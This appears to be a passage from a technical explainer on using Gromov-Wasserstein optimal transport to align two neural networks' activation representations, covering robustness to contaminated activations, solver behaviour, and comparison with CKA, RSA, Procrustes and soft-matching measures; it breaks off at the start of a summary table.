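# Gromov-Wasserstein alignment of two neural networks' representations, and its stability under contaminated activations

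## What does it mean to align the internal representations of two networks?

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment compares two collections of points using the distances within each collection. Researchers apply it to two neural networks by treating their activations as points and looking for the matching that best preserves these distances. The result is a number that measures how much the two internal geometries differ and a table that records which points correspond. The networks need not share any coordinates. However, a few outliers can change the number, the table or both.

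A neural network is a chain of layers, each a function that takes a vector of numbers from the previous layer and returns another vector. The vector a layer returns for one input, such as an image or a word fragment (a token), is its activation, and each entry belongs to one neuron. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the activations of N inputs into an N × D matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. They call this matrix the network's representation at that layer. Each row is a point in D-dimensional space, so the representation is a cloud of N points.

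Researchers compare representations to study how networks learn, how width and depth affect them, and how much of a large network's knowledge has been transferred to a smaller one. Outputs alone cannot answer these questions because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, two networks can behave alike and still use dissimilar representations.

### Why the coordinates do not line up

Subtracting one network's activation from the other's is not a reliable way to compare them. If the layers have different widths, the two vectors have different lengths and cannot be subtracted. Even if the widths are equal, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth entry in one network has no particular relation to the fifth entry in the other. One network's cloud of activations may also be a rotated copy of the other's.

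Suppose a two-neuron layer in one network places a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (3, 0) and a car at (0, 4). A three-neuron layer in another network places the cat at (1, 1, 1), the dog at (1, 1, 4) and the car at (1, 5, 1). Although the coordinates differ, the distances are the same in both layers: 3 from cat to dog, 4 from cat to car and 5 from dog to car.

According to Klabunde and colleagues, Euclidean distances stay the same when the neurons are reordered or when the cloud of representations is rotated, reflected or moved as a whole. Scaling the cloud multiplies every distance by the same factor, and a general linear map, which may stretch one direction more than another, distorts the distances. Comparing networks by distances therefore means choosing which differences count, and that choice is not always right. In some word embeddings, individual axes have a meaning, such as a scale from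 "dark" to "bright", and a rotation destroys that meaning.

### Inputs as points, or neurons as points

The points can be either the rows or the columns of the same matrix. Rows correspond to inputs or tokens, so a matching pairs an input in one network with an input in the other. If the points are columns, they are neurons. Researchers may also use learned features instead of neurons. These are directions in activation space that a separate procedure extracts because they seem to carry a recognisable meaning.

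Whether the points are neurons or inputs determines whether the two networks share coordinates. If each point is a neuron, it has one coordinate per input, which is its response to that input. Two networks that process the same inputs then share coordinates, so one can directly measure the distance between a neuron in the first and a neuron in the second. If each point is an input, it has one coordinate per neuron. The networks have no neurons in common, so a method can use only the distances within each network.

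Alignments of inputs are easier to check than alignments of neurons, because the true pairing of inputs is usually known. Both networks received the same list of inputs, so row 17 in one matrix and row 17 in the other come from the same image. Most measures of representational similarity take this pairing as given. A researcher can instead test a matching method by shuffling the rows of one matrix, running the method on the distances alone, and counting how many inputs it matches correctly. A random one-to-one matching of 1,000 inputs gets one right on average, so even a modest score is informative. Neurons have no known true pairing to check against, since two networks trained separately need not contain the same neurons.

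The score counts even errors that matter little, such as swapping two photographs of the same dog whose activations are nearly identical. A looser score that requires only a match within the right category would not count that swap as an error.

Methods that work without the pairing are called unsupervised alignment methods. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a solver that learns a correspondence without paired samples. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applies unsupervised alignment to deep networks and human judgments of how similar objects are. The human judgments are an extreme case of the coordinate problem because people can rate how alike two objects look, but the ratings have no coordinates.

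### Mass, matchings and ordinary optimal transport

Stating the matching problem exactly requires distances and weights. Each network has a distance matrix, with one entry for each pair of its points. A point's weight is called its mass, and the masses in each network sum to 1, so if N inputs are equally important, each has mass 1/N. A set of points with its distances and masses is called a metric measure space. Gong, Nietert and Goldfeld (2025) model whole datasets this way in *Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*.

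A matching is a table with a row for each point of the first network and a column for each point of the second. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of mass that goes from point i to point j. No entry is negative, and each row and column sums to the mass of its point. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, calls such a table a coupling or transport plan. A one-to-one pairing is the special case with a single nonzero entry in every row and column. Because mass can split, the two clouds may have different numbers of points.

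Ordinary optimal transport picks the matching with the lowest total cost. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) illustrates this with bakeries that supply cafés in Manhattan. In a small version of the problem, bakery A bakes 60 percent of the bread and bakery B bakes 40 percent, and two cafés each need half. The table gives the cost of moving one unit of bread along each route and the amount the cheapest plan sends along it.

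| | Café 1 (needs 0.5) | Café 2 (needs 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery A (has 0.6) | cost 1, sends 0.5 | cost 3, sends 0.1 |
| Bakery B (has 0.4) | cost 4, sends 0 | cost 2, sends 0.4 |

The plan has only one free number. If bakery A sends an amount s to café 1, the row and column sums fix the other three entries at 0.6 − s, 0.5 − s and s − 0.1. No entry can be negative, so s lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The total cost is 3.6 − 4s, which falls from 3.2 for the worst plan, at s = 0.1, to 1.6 for the best, at s = 0.5.

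This calculation needs a cost for every route from a bakery to a café. When the points are inputs represented by two networks, we have no such costs. *Shape-of-You* (2026), a paper on correspondences between objects in different images, calls a direct distance "meaningless" when the objects sit in arbitrary, unaligned coordinate frames. We can instead use each network's matrix of distances between inputs and choose the matching with the smallest average distortion, where distortion is the difference between a distance in one network and the corresponding distance in the other. That smallest average is the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance.

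### What counts as contamination

Contamination replaces a fraction of the points with arbitrary ones. In a network, the cause could be a corrupted input file, a token at which the layer produces enormous values, or someone tampering with the data. Statisticians speak of an "adversary" in all these cases, and Chao and Dobriban (2023) state in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* that the word also covers natural causes.

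Three definitions of contamination are common. The oldest is Huber's mixture model of 1964. If P is the clean distribution, then at 1 percent contamination the data come from 0.99 P + 0.01 H, where H can be any distribution. An adversary chooses H without seeing the sample, and can add points but not remove them. Kong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Gromov-Wasserstein for Graph Data*, state the guarantee for their robust version of the GW distance in this model.

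Under a total-variation budget, the adversary can remove points as well as add them. The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the share of mass that has to move, no matter how far, to turn one into the other. With a budget of 1 percent, the contaminated distribution has the form P − 0.01 Q₁ + 0.01 Q₂, a decomposition that *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) uses to distinguish this model from Huber's. If photographs of ships make up 1 percent of the inputs and form their own cluster, this adversary can erase the cluster, whereas under Huber's model 99 percent of its mass would remain. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) accordingly ranks TV contamination as strictly stronger than Huber contamination.

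The third definition applies to a finite sample. The adversary inspects the n activations and replaces up to a given fraction of them with arbitrary ones, so 1 percent of 1,000 activations allows ten replacements. This model is the most demanding because the adversary's choices can depend on the activations, and Diakonikolas and Kane adopt it because it generalises the weaker ones. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, note that it amounts to a TV budget between the clean and contaminated samples. Gong and colleagues use the TV budget for whole distributions and replacement for samples. They allow the full fraction in each network, so 1 percent can mean ten bad activations in each, and the ten need not come from the same inputs.

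A different kind of disturbance shifts every point slightly. For example, rounding a network's numbers to lower precision moves nearly all of its activations a little and none of them far. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) explains that TV distance is unsuitable for measuring such shifts because it depends only on whether two points are equal and ignores how far apart they are. Moving ten activations out of 1,000 to the far end of the space produces a TV distance of 0.01, while moving all 1,000 very slightly can produce a TV distance of 1, the maximum.

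The Wasserstein distance, which comes from ordinary optimal transport, measures how far points move. Chao and Dobriban contrast it with TV using a clean point X and its disturbed version X′. A TV bound limits the probability that X′ differs from X, while a Wasserstein bound limits the average length of X − X′. They prove that when every observation may shift, the plain average is the best possible estimator of the mean of a normal distribution under squared error, however large the permitted shift. But a single distant outlier can ruin the same average. The two kinds of disturbance therefore call for different remedies, and evidence that a method withstands one doesn't show that it withstands the other.

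Real activations may contain both outliers and shifts. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) studies this combination, calling the outliers "global" corruptions and the shifts "local" ones. It also shows that small shifts in each coordinate can add up to a large one in high dimensions. Independent Gaussian noise of size ρ in each of d coordinates moves a point by about ρ√d. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, √d is 64, so noise of size 0.01 per neuron moves an activation by about 0.64.

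### The distance and the matching can fail separately

The GW distance is a single number, and it can stay the same even when the matching, which is a table, changes. Suppose again that the inputs are a cat, a dog and a car, with equal masses. In both networks the cat and the dog are 3 apart, and the car is 5.00 from the cat and 5.02 from the dog. The correct matching has no distortion, so the GW distance is 0. If the car in the second network shifts by less than 0.07, it can end up 5.02 from the cat and 5.00 from the dog. The new triangle is a mirror image of the old one, so the GW distance is still exactly 0, but the matching that attains it now pairs each network's cat with the other network's dog. Two of the three inputs therefore have the wrong partner.

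The opposite happens if, before any such shift, we double all the second network's activations. Every distance in that network doubles, and the GW distance (here the square root of the average squared distortion) rises from 0 to about 3.6, but the best matching is still the correct one. If we expand the squared distortions, each network's squared distances have the same sum under every matching. Only the products of a distance in one network and its counterpart in the other depend on the matching. Doubling the second network's activations doubles these products for every matching, so the ranking of the matchings doesn't change.

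In ordinary transport, too, even a perfectly accurate cost does not always determine the matching. Peyré gives an example in which a row of points moves to an overlapping row further along, and the cost is the distance travelled. Suppose the points are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the targets are at 3, 4, 5 and 6. One plan moves every point two steps, and another leaves 3 and 4 where they are and sends 1 to 5 and 2 to 6. Both plans have an average cost of 2, the lowest possible, but they have no pair in common.

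The distance is enough to track whether two versions of a model are diverging, but transferring labels from one network's inputs to another's requires the matching, however accurate the distance is.

Existing theory covers the GW distance more fully than the matching. Peyré proves that if the distribution of points in each network changes while the underlying spaces stay fixed, the GW distance changes by at most twice the sum of the Wasserstein distances the two distributions move. Small shifts therefore change the GW distance only slightly, but the theorem does not limit how much the matching can change, and in the mirrored triangle it changes a great deal. Kong and colleagues warn that a small fraction of outliers can affect both the distance and the matching. Gong and colleagues set out to protect the distance "without explicitly addressing the robustness of the alignment plan itself".

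## How does the Gromov-Wasserstein distance match points that share no coordinates?

The GW distance depends on matched pairs taken two at a time. Suppose we match input 1 of one network with input b of another, and input 2 with input c. We can then compare the distance from 1 to 2 in the first network with the distance from b to c in the second.

### The definition and its two exponents

Mémoli (2011), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching*, defined the distance to compare shapes and datasets. Suppose we draw two cells of the matching table at random, each with probability equal to its mass. The first cell gives a pair (x, y) and the second a pair (x′, y′), with x and x′ in the first network and y and y′ in the second. The distortion of this draw is |d₁(x, x′) − d₂(y, y′)|, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances within the two networks. Mémoli raises the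 distortion to a power p, averages over all draws, takes the p-th root and minimises the result over all matchings. A larger p gives large distortions more influence.

Later work adds a second exponent, q, which applies to the distances before the subtraction. In the form that Gong and colleagues use, the distance is

GW(p, q) = min over T of ( E |d₁(x, x′)^q − d₂(y, y′)^q|^p )^(1/p),

where T is a matching and E is the average over draws from it. Setting q = 1 gives Mémoli's distance, apart from a factor of ½ in his version, which has no effect on the matching.

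For two finite clouds with p = 2 and q = 1, the average is a sum:

cost(T) = Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Aᵢₖ − Bⱼₗ)² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ

Here i and k run over the points of the first network, and j and l over the points of the second. Aᵢₖ is the distance between points i and k, and Bⱼₗ is the distance between points j and l. Tᵢⱼ is the mass that the matching moves from i to j. The rows and columns of T must have the same sums as in ordinary transport. The GW distance is the square root of the smallest cost.

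The choice of q matters when comparing results from different papers. Mémoli's theorems and the examples below use plain distances (q = 1), while Gong and colleagues prove their robustness results for squared distances (p = q = 2). "Squared loss" means that the distortion is squared (p = 2), whatever the value of q.

Squaring the distances gives more weight to pairs of points that are far apart. Suppose one distance is 3 in the first network and 4 in the second, and another is 30 in the first and 31 in the second. With q = 1, each contributes a squared distortion of 1. With q = 2, the short distance contributes (16 − 9)² = 49 and the long one (961 − 900)² = 3,721. For this reason, Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, consider squared distances too brittle for most applications. Many algorithms use them anyway because they simplify the algebra.

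### Three points in each network

Suppose network A has points 1, 2 and 3, with distances d(1,2) = 3, d(2,3) = 4 and d(1,3) = 5. Network B has points a, b and c, with distances d(a,b) = 5, d(b,c) = 3 and d(a,c) = 4. Every point has mass 1/3. For each of the six one-to-one matchings, the table gives the distance in B that corresponds to each distance in A.

| Matching | Against 3 (1 to 2) | Against 4 (2 to 3) | Against 5 (1 to 3) | Cost |
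|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-b, 2-c, 3-a | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1-a, 2-c, 3-b | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4/9 |
| 1-c, 2-b, 3-a | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4/9 |
| 1-a, 2-b, 3-c | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12/9 |
| 1-c, 2-a, 3-b | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12/9 |
| 1-b, 2-a, 3-c | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16/9 |

The matching 1-a, 2-b, 3-c has squared distortions of (3 − 5)² = 4, (4 − 3)² = 1 and (5 − 4)² = 1, which add up to 6. The sum over i, j, k and l counts each pair of points in both orders, which doubles the total to 12. Each term has the weight 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the cost is 12/9. The matching 1-b, 2-c, 3-a has no distortion, so the calculation gives a GW distance of 0 between the two networks without using any coordinates.

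Now let all the distances in both networks equal 3, so that both triangles are equilateral. All six one-to-one matchings then have zero mismatch, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is exactly 0 but gives no reason to prefer any of them. If point 1 and point b come from the same photograph, a solver that picks among the six at random pairs them correctly one time in three. A cloud of real activations is rarely so regular, but parts of it may be. If a few inputs are all about equally far from one another and from everything else, swapping their matches barely changes the total mismatch.

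### What the distance ignores

The cost depends on the activations only through A and B, so with Euclidean distances it doesn't change if we rotate, reflect or translate the activations, or list the points in a different order. All other changes affect it. A lemma in *Shape Matching using Gromov-Hausdorff distances* states that if two lists of points in the same Euclidean space have equal corresponding pairwise distances, a rigid motion carries one list onto the other. If the two layers have different widths, we can pad the narrower layer's activations with zeros and apply the lemma.

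Mémoli proved that the GW distance is a metric if we treat two clouds as the same when a distance-preserving map carries one onto the other along with its masses. The distance is then symmetric, equals 0 only for clouds that are the same in this sense, and obeys the triangle inequality. To prove the triangle inequality for networks X, Y and Z, Mémoli joins the best matching from X to Z with the best matching from Z to Y. This gives a matching from X to Y whose distortion is at most the sum of their distortions.

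Without the root in the definition, the costs can violate the triangle inequality. For example, if three networks have two equally weighted points each, and the points are 1 apart in the first network, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, then the cost is 0.5 between the first and second networks, 0.5 between the second and third, and 2 between the first and third. The direct cost of 2 exceeds the sum of the other two. The square roots, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, satisfy the inequality.

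The entries of A and B are not always true distances. According to *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023), the metric property still holds when they are powers of a true distance. This covers cosine dissimilarity (one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations), which is half the squared Euclidean distance between the activations after both are scaled to length 1. For arbitrary dissimilarities, such as people's similarity ratings, the metric property is guaranteed only under a looser notion of sameness, according to *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025). Under this notion, for example, one point may split into several identical copies.

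### What happens when the scale changes

The GW distance does depend on scale. If we multiply every distance in both networks by 10, the GW distance in Gong and colleagues' form grows by a factor of 10 for q = 1 and 100 for q = 2. If only one network's distances grow, the GW distance can reflect little besides the difference in scale. Mémoli shows that the GW distance is never smaller than the gap between the two networks' typical distances (up to the same factor of ½), which for p = 2 are root mean squares. In the 3-4-5 example, doubling network B's distances raises their root mean square from 3.33 to 6.67 and the GW distance from 0 to 3.33, which equals the gap between the two networks' root mean squares.

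Doubling the second network's activations in the cat, dog and car example left the best full matching unchanged. That example used p = 2 and q = 1, and *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between spheres* (Arya, Auddy and colleagues, 2023) derives an expansion that gives the same result for q = 2. The result does not hold for p = 1. In the 3-4-5 example, doubling makes network B's distances 6, 8 and 10, which all exceed every distance in network A. Each absolute difference is then a distance in B minus a distance in A, so the total is 24 − 12 = 12 for all six one-to-one matchings, and it no longer distinguishes the correct one.

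Dividing each distance matrix by a typical distance removes differences in scale. Before comparing tree diagrams produced by a clustering algorithm, Mémoli scaled each so that its largest distance was 1, which left only differences in shape. For activations, the mean distance is a safer divisor than the largest, because a single extreme activation can determine the largest distance.

### Conditional gradient: a sequence of ordinary transport problems

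Three points can be matched one-to-one in six ways, but 1,000 points can be matched in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, too many to check. The cost also contains products of entries of T, which ordinary transport solvers cannot handle. The conditional gradient method, also known as Frank-Wolfe, solves this by fixing one of the two factors in each product.

1. Start from some matching T. The usual choice spreads each point's mass over all the points of the other network in proportion to their masses.
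2. Compute a price for every possible pair: Pᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ (Aᵢₖ − Bⱼₗ)² Tₖₗ. This is the average squared distortion that results from sending i to j while all other mass stays where T puts it.
3. Solve the ordinary transport problem with these prices. Call the solution S.
4. Replace T by (1 − α)T + αS, with the α between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest cost. Along this line the cost is a quadratic function of α, so the best value is easy to find.
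5. Return to step 2, and stop when S is no cheaper than T at the current prices.

The price table plays the part of the delivery costs from bakeries to cafés. No one has to supply it, because it follows from the two distance matrices and the current guess. In the 3-4-5 example, the spread-out starting table has 1/9 in every cell and a cost of 8. Its prices are these:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
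| 1 | 9.00 | 8.44 | 7.22 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 7.22 | 5.78 |
| 3 | 9.33 | 9.00 | 8.00 |

The one-to-one matching with the lowest total is 1-b, 2-c, 3-a, at 23.56, while the other five total between 23.78 and 24.44. Moving a fraction α of the way from the starting table to this matching changes the objective to 8 − (8α + 208α²)/27, which falls to 0 at α = 1, so the method finds the correct matching in one step.

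The solver succeeds here because each point in a cloud has a different average distance to the cloud's points. Only these averages affect the first matching when the solver starts with every point's weight spread evenly over the other cloud. They are 8/3, 7/3 and 3 for points 1, 2 and 3, and 3, 8/3 and 7/3 for a, b and c, so the first step pairs points with equal averages. Mémoli's own solver also works through a series of linear problems, and it starts from a matching based on the same kind of average.

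### Local minima and restarts

Starting from a different table can lead to a different answer. Suppose the method starts from the wrong matching 1-a, 2-b, 3-c. Computed from this matching, the mismatch between each point and its current partner is at most 5/3, while the mismatch with any other partner is at least 25/3. The transport plan with the lowest mismatch is therefore the current matching, so the method stops there, with an overall mismatch of 12/9.

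The other partners score worse because the method scores them against the current matching. If a little of point 1's mass moves from a to b, point 1 is split between two places that are 5 apart, although its distance to itself is 0. A complete reshuffle would lower the objective, but every small move towards one raises it. A matching is a local minimum when every small move away from it raises the objective. In this example, all six one-to-one matchings are local minima, and five of them are wrong.

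This is typical for Euclidean distances. A formula in Marks, Rioux and Passeggeri (2026), *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods*, implies that if we blend two matchings, the objective for the blend is at least the corresponding blend of their objectives. Some unblended matching therefore attains the minimum. When both clouds have the same number of equally weighted points, that matching is one-to-one. This suits a researcher who wants a list of pairs, but finding the matching means searching a vast number of isolated candidates. Houry and colleagues note that the problem is equivalent to the quadratic assignment problem, a classic task of placing facilities so that busy pairs end up close together. It is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

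The standard remedy is to run the solver from many starting points and keep the matching with the lowest objective value. Houry and colleagues used 500 random starts to match two poses of a human figure, one with its arms raised and one running. They found 25 distinct local minima, and 82 percent of the starts ended in the best eight. The lowest minimum was reached from more starts than any other and aligned the limbs correctly. Others swapped body parts, most prominently left and right.

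A researcher who tests the method on shuffled inputs has to select among restarts by objective value alone, because choosing the run that recovers the most true pairs would use the answer withheld from the method. Known pairs can legitimately help at the start. Houry and colleagues guided another match with five landmarks, at the top of the head and the ends of the arms and legs. The same approach would work for two networks if a few inputs had known partners, as long as those inputs were excluded from the score.

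Because a solver may stop too early, the value it reports is an upper limit on the GW distance. Mémoli derives several lower limits that take much less computation. One compares the distribution of all distances in one cloud with that in the other. If a lower limit equals the solver's value, the matching is optimal. If it is smaller, the matching may still be optimal, because a lower limit can fall below the GW distance. For example, Mémoli constructs two different clouds for which all three of his main lower limits are 0.

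Another check is to run a solver on a problem with a known answer. Arya and colleagues worked out the exact distance between spheres of different dimensions, using squared Euclidean distances. The best matching between a sphere and a circle treats the circle as the sphere's equator and sends each point on the sphere to the equator point with the same longitude. In Gong and colleagues' units, the distance between the two is about 0.93. If a solver returns a much larger value, it has stopped at a poor solution or the sample has too few points.

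Imperfect solutions can still be useful for classifying shapes. Mémoli reduced 72 three-dimensional models in seven classes, including camels, cats and horses, to 50 points each, then assigned each model to the class of its nearest labelled example. The error rate was 2.5 percent using the solver's GW values and 14.1 percent using only a lower limit on the GW distance, based on each point's average distance to the others.

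### Entropic regularization and Sinkhorn steps

The second standard solver makes each transport problem easier by rewarding matchings that spread their mass. It minimises cost(T) + τ·KL(T), where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(T) measures how far T is from the fully spread table, and τ, often called the temperature, sets the strength of the reward.

The solver first computes the table P as before. It then gives each cell of a new table the value aᵢ bⱼ exp(−2Pᵢⱼ/τ), where aᵢ and bⱼ are the masses of the two points, so that pairs with small Pᵢⱼ get large entries. Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales every row of this new table to its required sum, then every column, and keeps alternating until both sets of sums are right to within a tolerance. The result is the new T, which the solver uses to recompute P and repeat the cycle.

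In the 3-4-5 example with τ = 0.1, one cycle from the spread-out start puts 81 to 91 percent of each point's mass on its correct partner. With τ = 1, the share is 35 to 48 percent, not far above the starting 33 percent, and sharpening the matching takes more cycles. To turn a blurred matching into a list of pairs, a researcher can take the largest entry in each row, although this may give two points the same partner.

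The effect of the temperature τ depends on the scale of the distances. If both networks' distances grow tenfold, τ must grow a hundredfold to produce the same matching. Doubling only one network's distances doesn't change the exact matching, but it has the same effect on the entropic matching as halving τ.

The reward for spreading also biases the value, so an entropic comparison of a network with itself generally gives a positive number instead of 0. Houry and colleagues correct this by subtracting half of each network's comparison with itself. For a class of dissimilarities that includes plain and squared Euclidean distances, they prove that the corrected value is never negative and is 0 for clouds with identical geometry. At a high temperature τ, it can also be 0 for clouds with different geometry, so the choice of τ still matters.

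### Time and memory

Computed directly, the Gromov-Wasserstein objective for two clouds of 1,000 points is a sum of 10¹² terms. With p = 2, we can expand the square, and the only slow part left is the matrix product of A, T and B, which takes about two billion multiplications and grows with the cube of the number of points N. Marks and colleagues put an exact ordinary transport problem at N³ log N operations and an entropic one at N² log N. Entropic steps are therefore faster, but the standard solver still needs cubic time for the matrix product.

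Memory can run out before running time becomes a problem. A table for 25,000 points has 625 million entries and takes 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the standard solver needs several such tables.

Houry and colleagues avoid storing A and B by representing each point as a vector, chosen so that the squared distance between two vectors equals the corresponding entry of A or B. If those entries are squared Euclidean distances, the vectors are the activations with their mean subtracted. From the current matching, the solver computes a matrix Γ that records which directions in one network vary together with which directions in the other. It uses Γ to map the second network's vectors into the first network's space, which in effect gives the two networks shared coordinates. It then adds half of each vector's original squared length as an extra coordinate and solves an ordinary entropic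 transport problem in that space. The solver recomputes Γ from the new matching and repeats these steps.

The size of Γ depends on the length of the vectors, not on the number of points N, so memory grows in proportion to N and the time per step in proportion to N². A multiscale version saves more time by running the first cycles on small subsamples. Houry and colleagues timed it on pairs of three-dimensional shapes, using a laptop with 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

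| Points in each cloud | Standard entropic solver (2016) | Low-rank solver (2022) | Multiscale solver (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 81 s | 15 s | 2 s |
| 10,000 | 426 s | 45 s | 5 s |
| 25,000 | out of memory | 54 s | 10 s |
| 100,000 | out of memory | 2,444 s | 196 s |
| 177,000 | out of memory | over an hour | 355 s |

On the two smallest problems, the faster multiscale solver matched or slightly improved on the standard solver's objective value. But most of these runs used vectors of only 20 entries, which captured 80 to 90 percent of the variation in the shapes. Activations with thousands of coordinates may need longer vectors, which would increase memory use and much of the computation. The timings also cover one run each, so 500 restarts at full size would take much longer.

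### Whether the solver settles

The standard entropic solver sometimes never settles on a matching. Marks and colleagues rebuilt an example from Houry and colleagues with two clouds of 15 points, in which the entries of A and B are Euclidean distances raised to the sixth power. The solver converged at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 0.01 it alternated between two matchings indefinitely.

Marks and colleagues average each new matching with the previous one, which prevents the solver from overshooting. On a larger problem with sixth powers, the standard solver did not converge within 300 cycles in any of ten runs. With equal weight on the old and new matchings, it converged in nine of ten, in 4.7 seconds on average. A more elaborate method converged in all ten but took 106 seconds.

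The standard solver did not need averaging for the more common distances. With squared Euclidean distances and distances along the surface of a sphere, it converged in all 20 runs and was the fastest method tested. This agrees with Houry and colleagues' proof that the objective never increases from one cycle to the next for their class of dissimilarities. Averaging therefore matters mainly to researchers who build A and B from less regular dissimilarities. The proof for the averaged method requires steps so small that Marks and colleagues called them prohibitive and used larger ones in their experiments.

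Liang and Yang (2026), in *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov–Wasserstein Optimal Transport*, close a similar gap for solvers without the entropic term. These solvers take a step that lowers the objective and then restore the row and column sums. Earlier proofs assumed exact restoration, but in practice the solvers restore the sums only approximately. Liang and Yang give a test for how much error is tolerable and prove that, for p = 2, the solver converges when the error passes this test.

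All of these proofs show convergence to a stationary point, a matching at which the solver finds no direction of improvement, but this can be much worse than the best matching. In the equilateral example, the spread-out starting table gives all nine pairs the same penalty, so a Sinkhorn step returns the same table. The entropic solver therefore converges immediately with an objective value of 4, although the GW distance is 0 and the table contains no information about which point belongs with which.

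## How does it differ from CKA, RSA, Procrustes and soft matching?

Most measures of representational similarity are easier to compute than the GW distance because they use the known pairing of inputs and only have to account for the lack of correspondence between the two networks' neurons.

### Scores that rely on known pairs of inputs

Let X and Y be two networks' activation matrices for the same n inputs, with each column shifted so that its mean is 0. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing them by linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

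CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. The same score also has a reading in terms of inputs. If we tabulate the dot products between all pairs of inputs within each network, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

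Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes the distance between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, describe rank correlation as the traditional choice, while *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* uses ordinary correlation.

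RSA is closely related to GW. If we fix the matching in GW (with p = 2) to the known pairing, the objective becomes the average of (Aᵢₖ − Bᵢₖ)² over all pairs of inputs. Only the sum of the products AᵢₖBᵢₖ in this average involves both networks, and ordinary correlation is a centred and rescaled version of that sum. GW therefore optimises over matchings the kind of agreement that RSA measures at a fixed one.

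The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two networks' activations remain after the best rotation or reflection of one set onto the other. If the activation matrices X and Y are scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. Williams and colleagues prove that it obeys the triangle inequality, which CKA and RSA can violate.

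Other scores ignore the sizes of distances and use only their order. The mutual nearest neighbours score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over inputs. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) instead measure how often the two networks order pairs of distances the same way. Their Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of triplets for which both networks agree on whether input i is closer to j than to k. Their Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) is the share of quadruplets for which both networks agree on whether i and j are closer together than k and l. Without ties, TSI equals 1 for n inputs exactly when both networks give every input the same k nearest neighbours for every k from 1 to n − 2. A few outliers can change either index only slightly.

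### Soft matching pairs neurons

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, treat neurons as the points, so they can compare two neurons directly by their responses to the same inputs. The soft-matching distance is

( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )^(1/2),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are columns of X and Y, scaled as for Procrustes, and P is a matching that gives every neuron in a network the same mass. This is ordinary optimal transport, so the two layers may have different widths.

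The mass constraint prevents a wide layer from looking similar to everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, with no correlation between the two sets, and network Z contains copies of all six. If each neuron in X and Y is matched to its best partner in Z without this constraint, both networks score 1 against Z, although they score 0 against each other. The correlation version of soft matching gives 0.5 for both comparisons with Z, because half of Z's neurons must be matched to uncorrelated neurons.

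Soft matching is also sensitive to rotation. Khosla and Williams illustrated this with the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier in which many neurons detect edges. Randomly rotating the layer's activations scrambles these detectors but leaves CKA and Procrustes scores unchanged. They then compared separately trained image classifiers while gradually rotating one network's activations. Soft-matching similarity fell as the rotation grew, even between networks with different architectures or training sets. Individual neurons in these networks therefore resemble each other more than chance would predict. GW on inputs cannot detect this resemblance, because rotation doesn't change the distances it compares.

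### The same three inputs under each measure

Suppose a network places a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (3, 0) and a car at (0, 4), and a second network is an exact copy. The table shows how each measure responds to one change in the copy. QSI is missing because it needs four inputs.

| Measure (value for the exact copy) | Cat and dog rows swapped | Cloud rotated by 45° | Activations doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
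| Linear CKA (1) | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation (1) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0) | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 (1) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| TSI (1) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft-matching distance (0) | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0 |
| GW distance, p = 2 and q = 1 (0) | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |

The swap affects every measure except GW, whose best matching pairs the first network's cat with the row now labelled "dog". Ignoring the swap is useful if it is a bookkeeping error, but the GW distance would also be 0 if the second network really represented cats the way the first represents dogs.

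### Four points of comparison

| Measure | Needs the pairing of inputs? | Changes that leave the score the same | Returns a matching? | Global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
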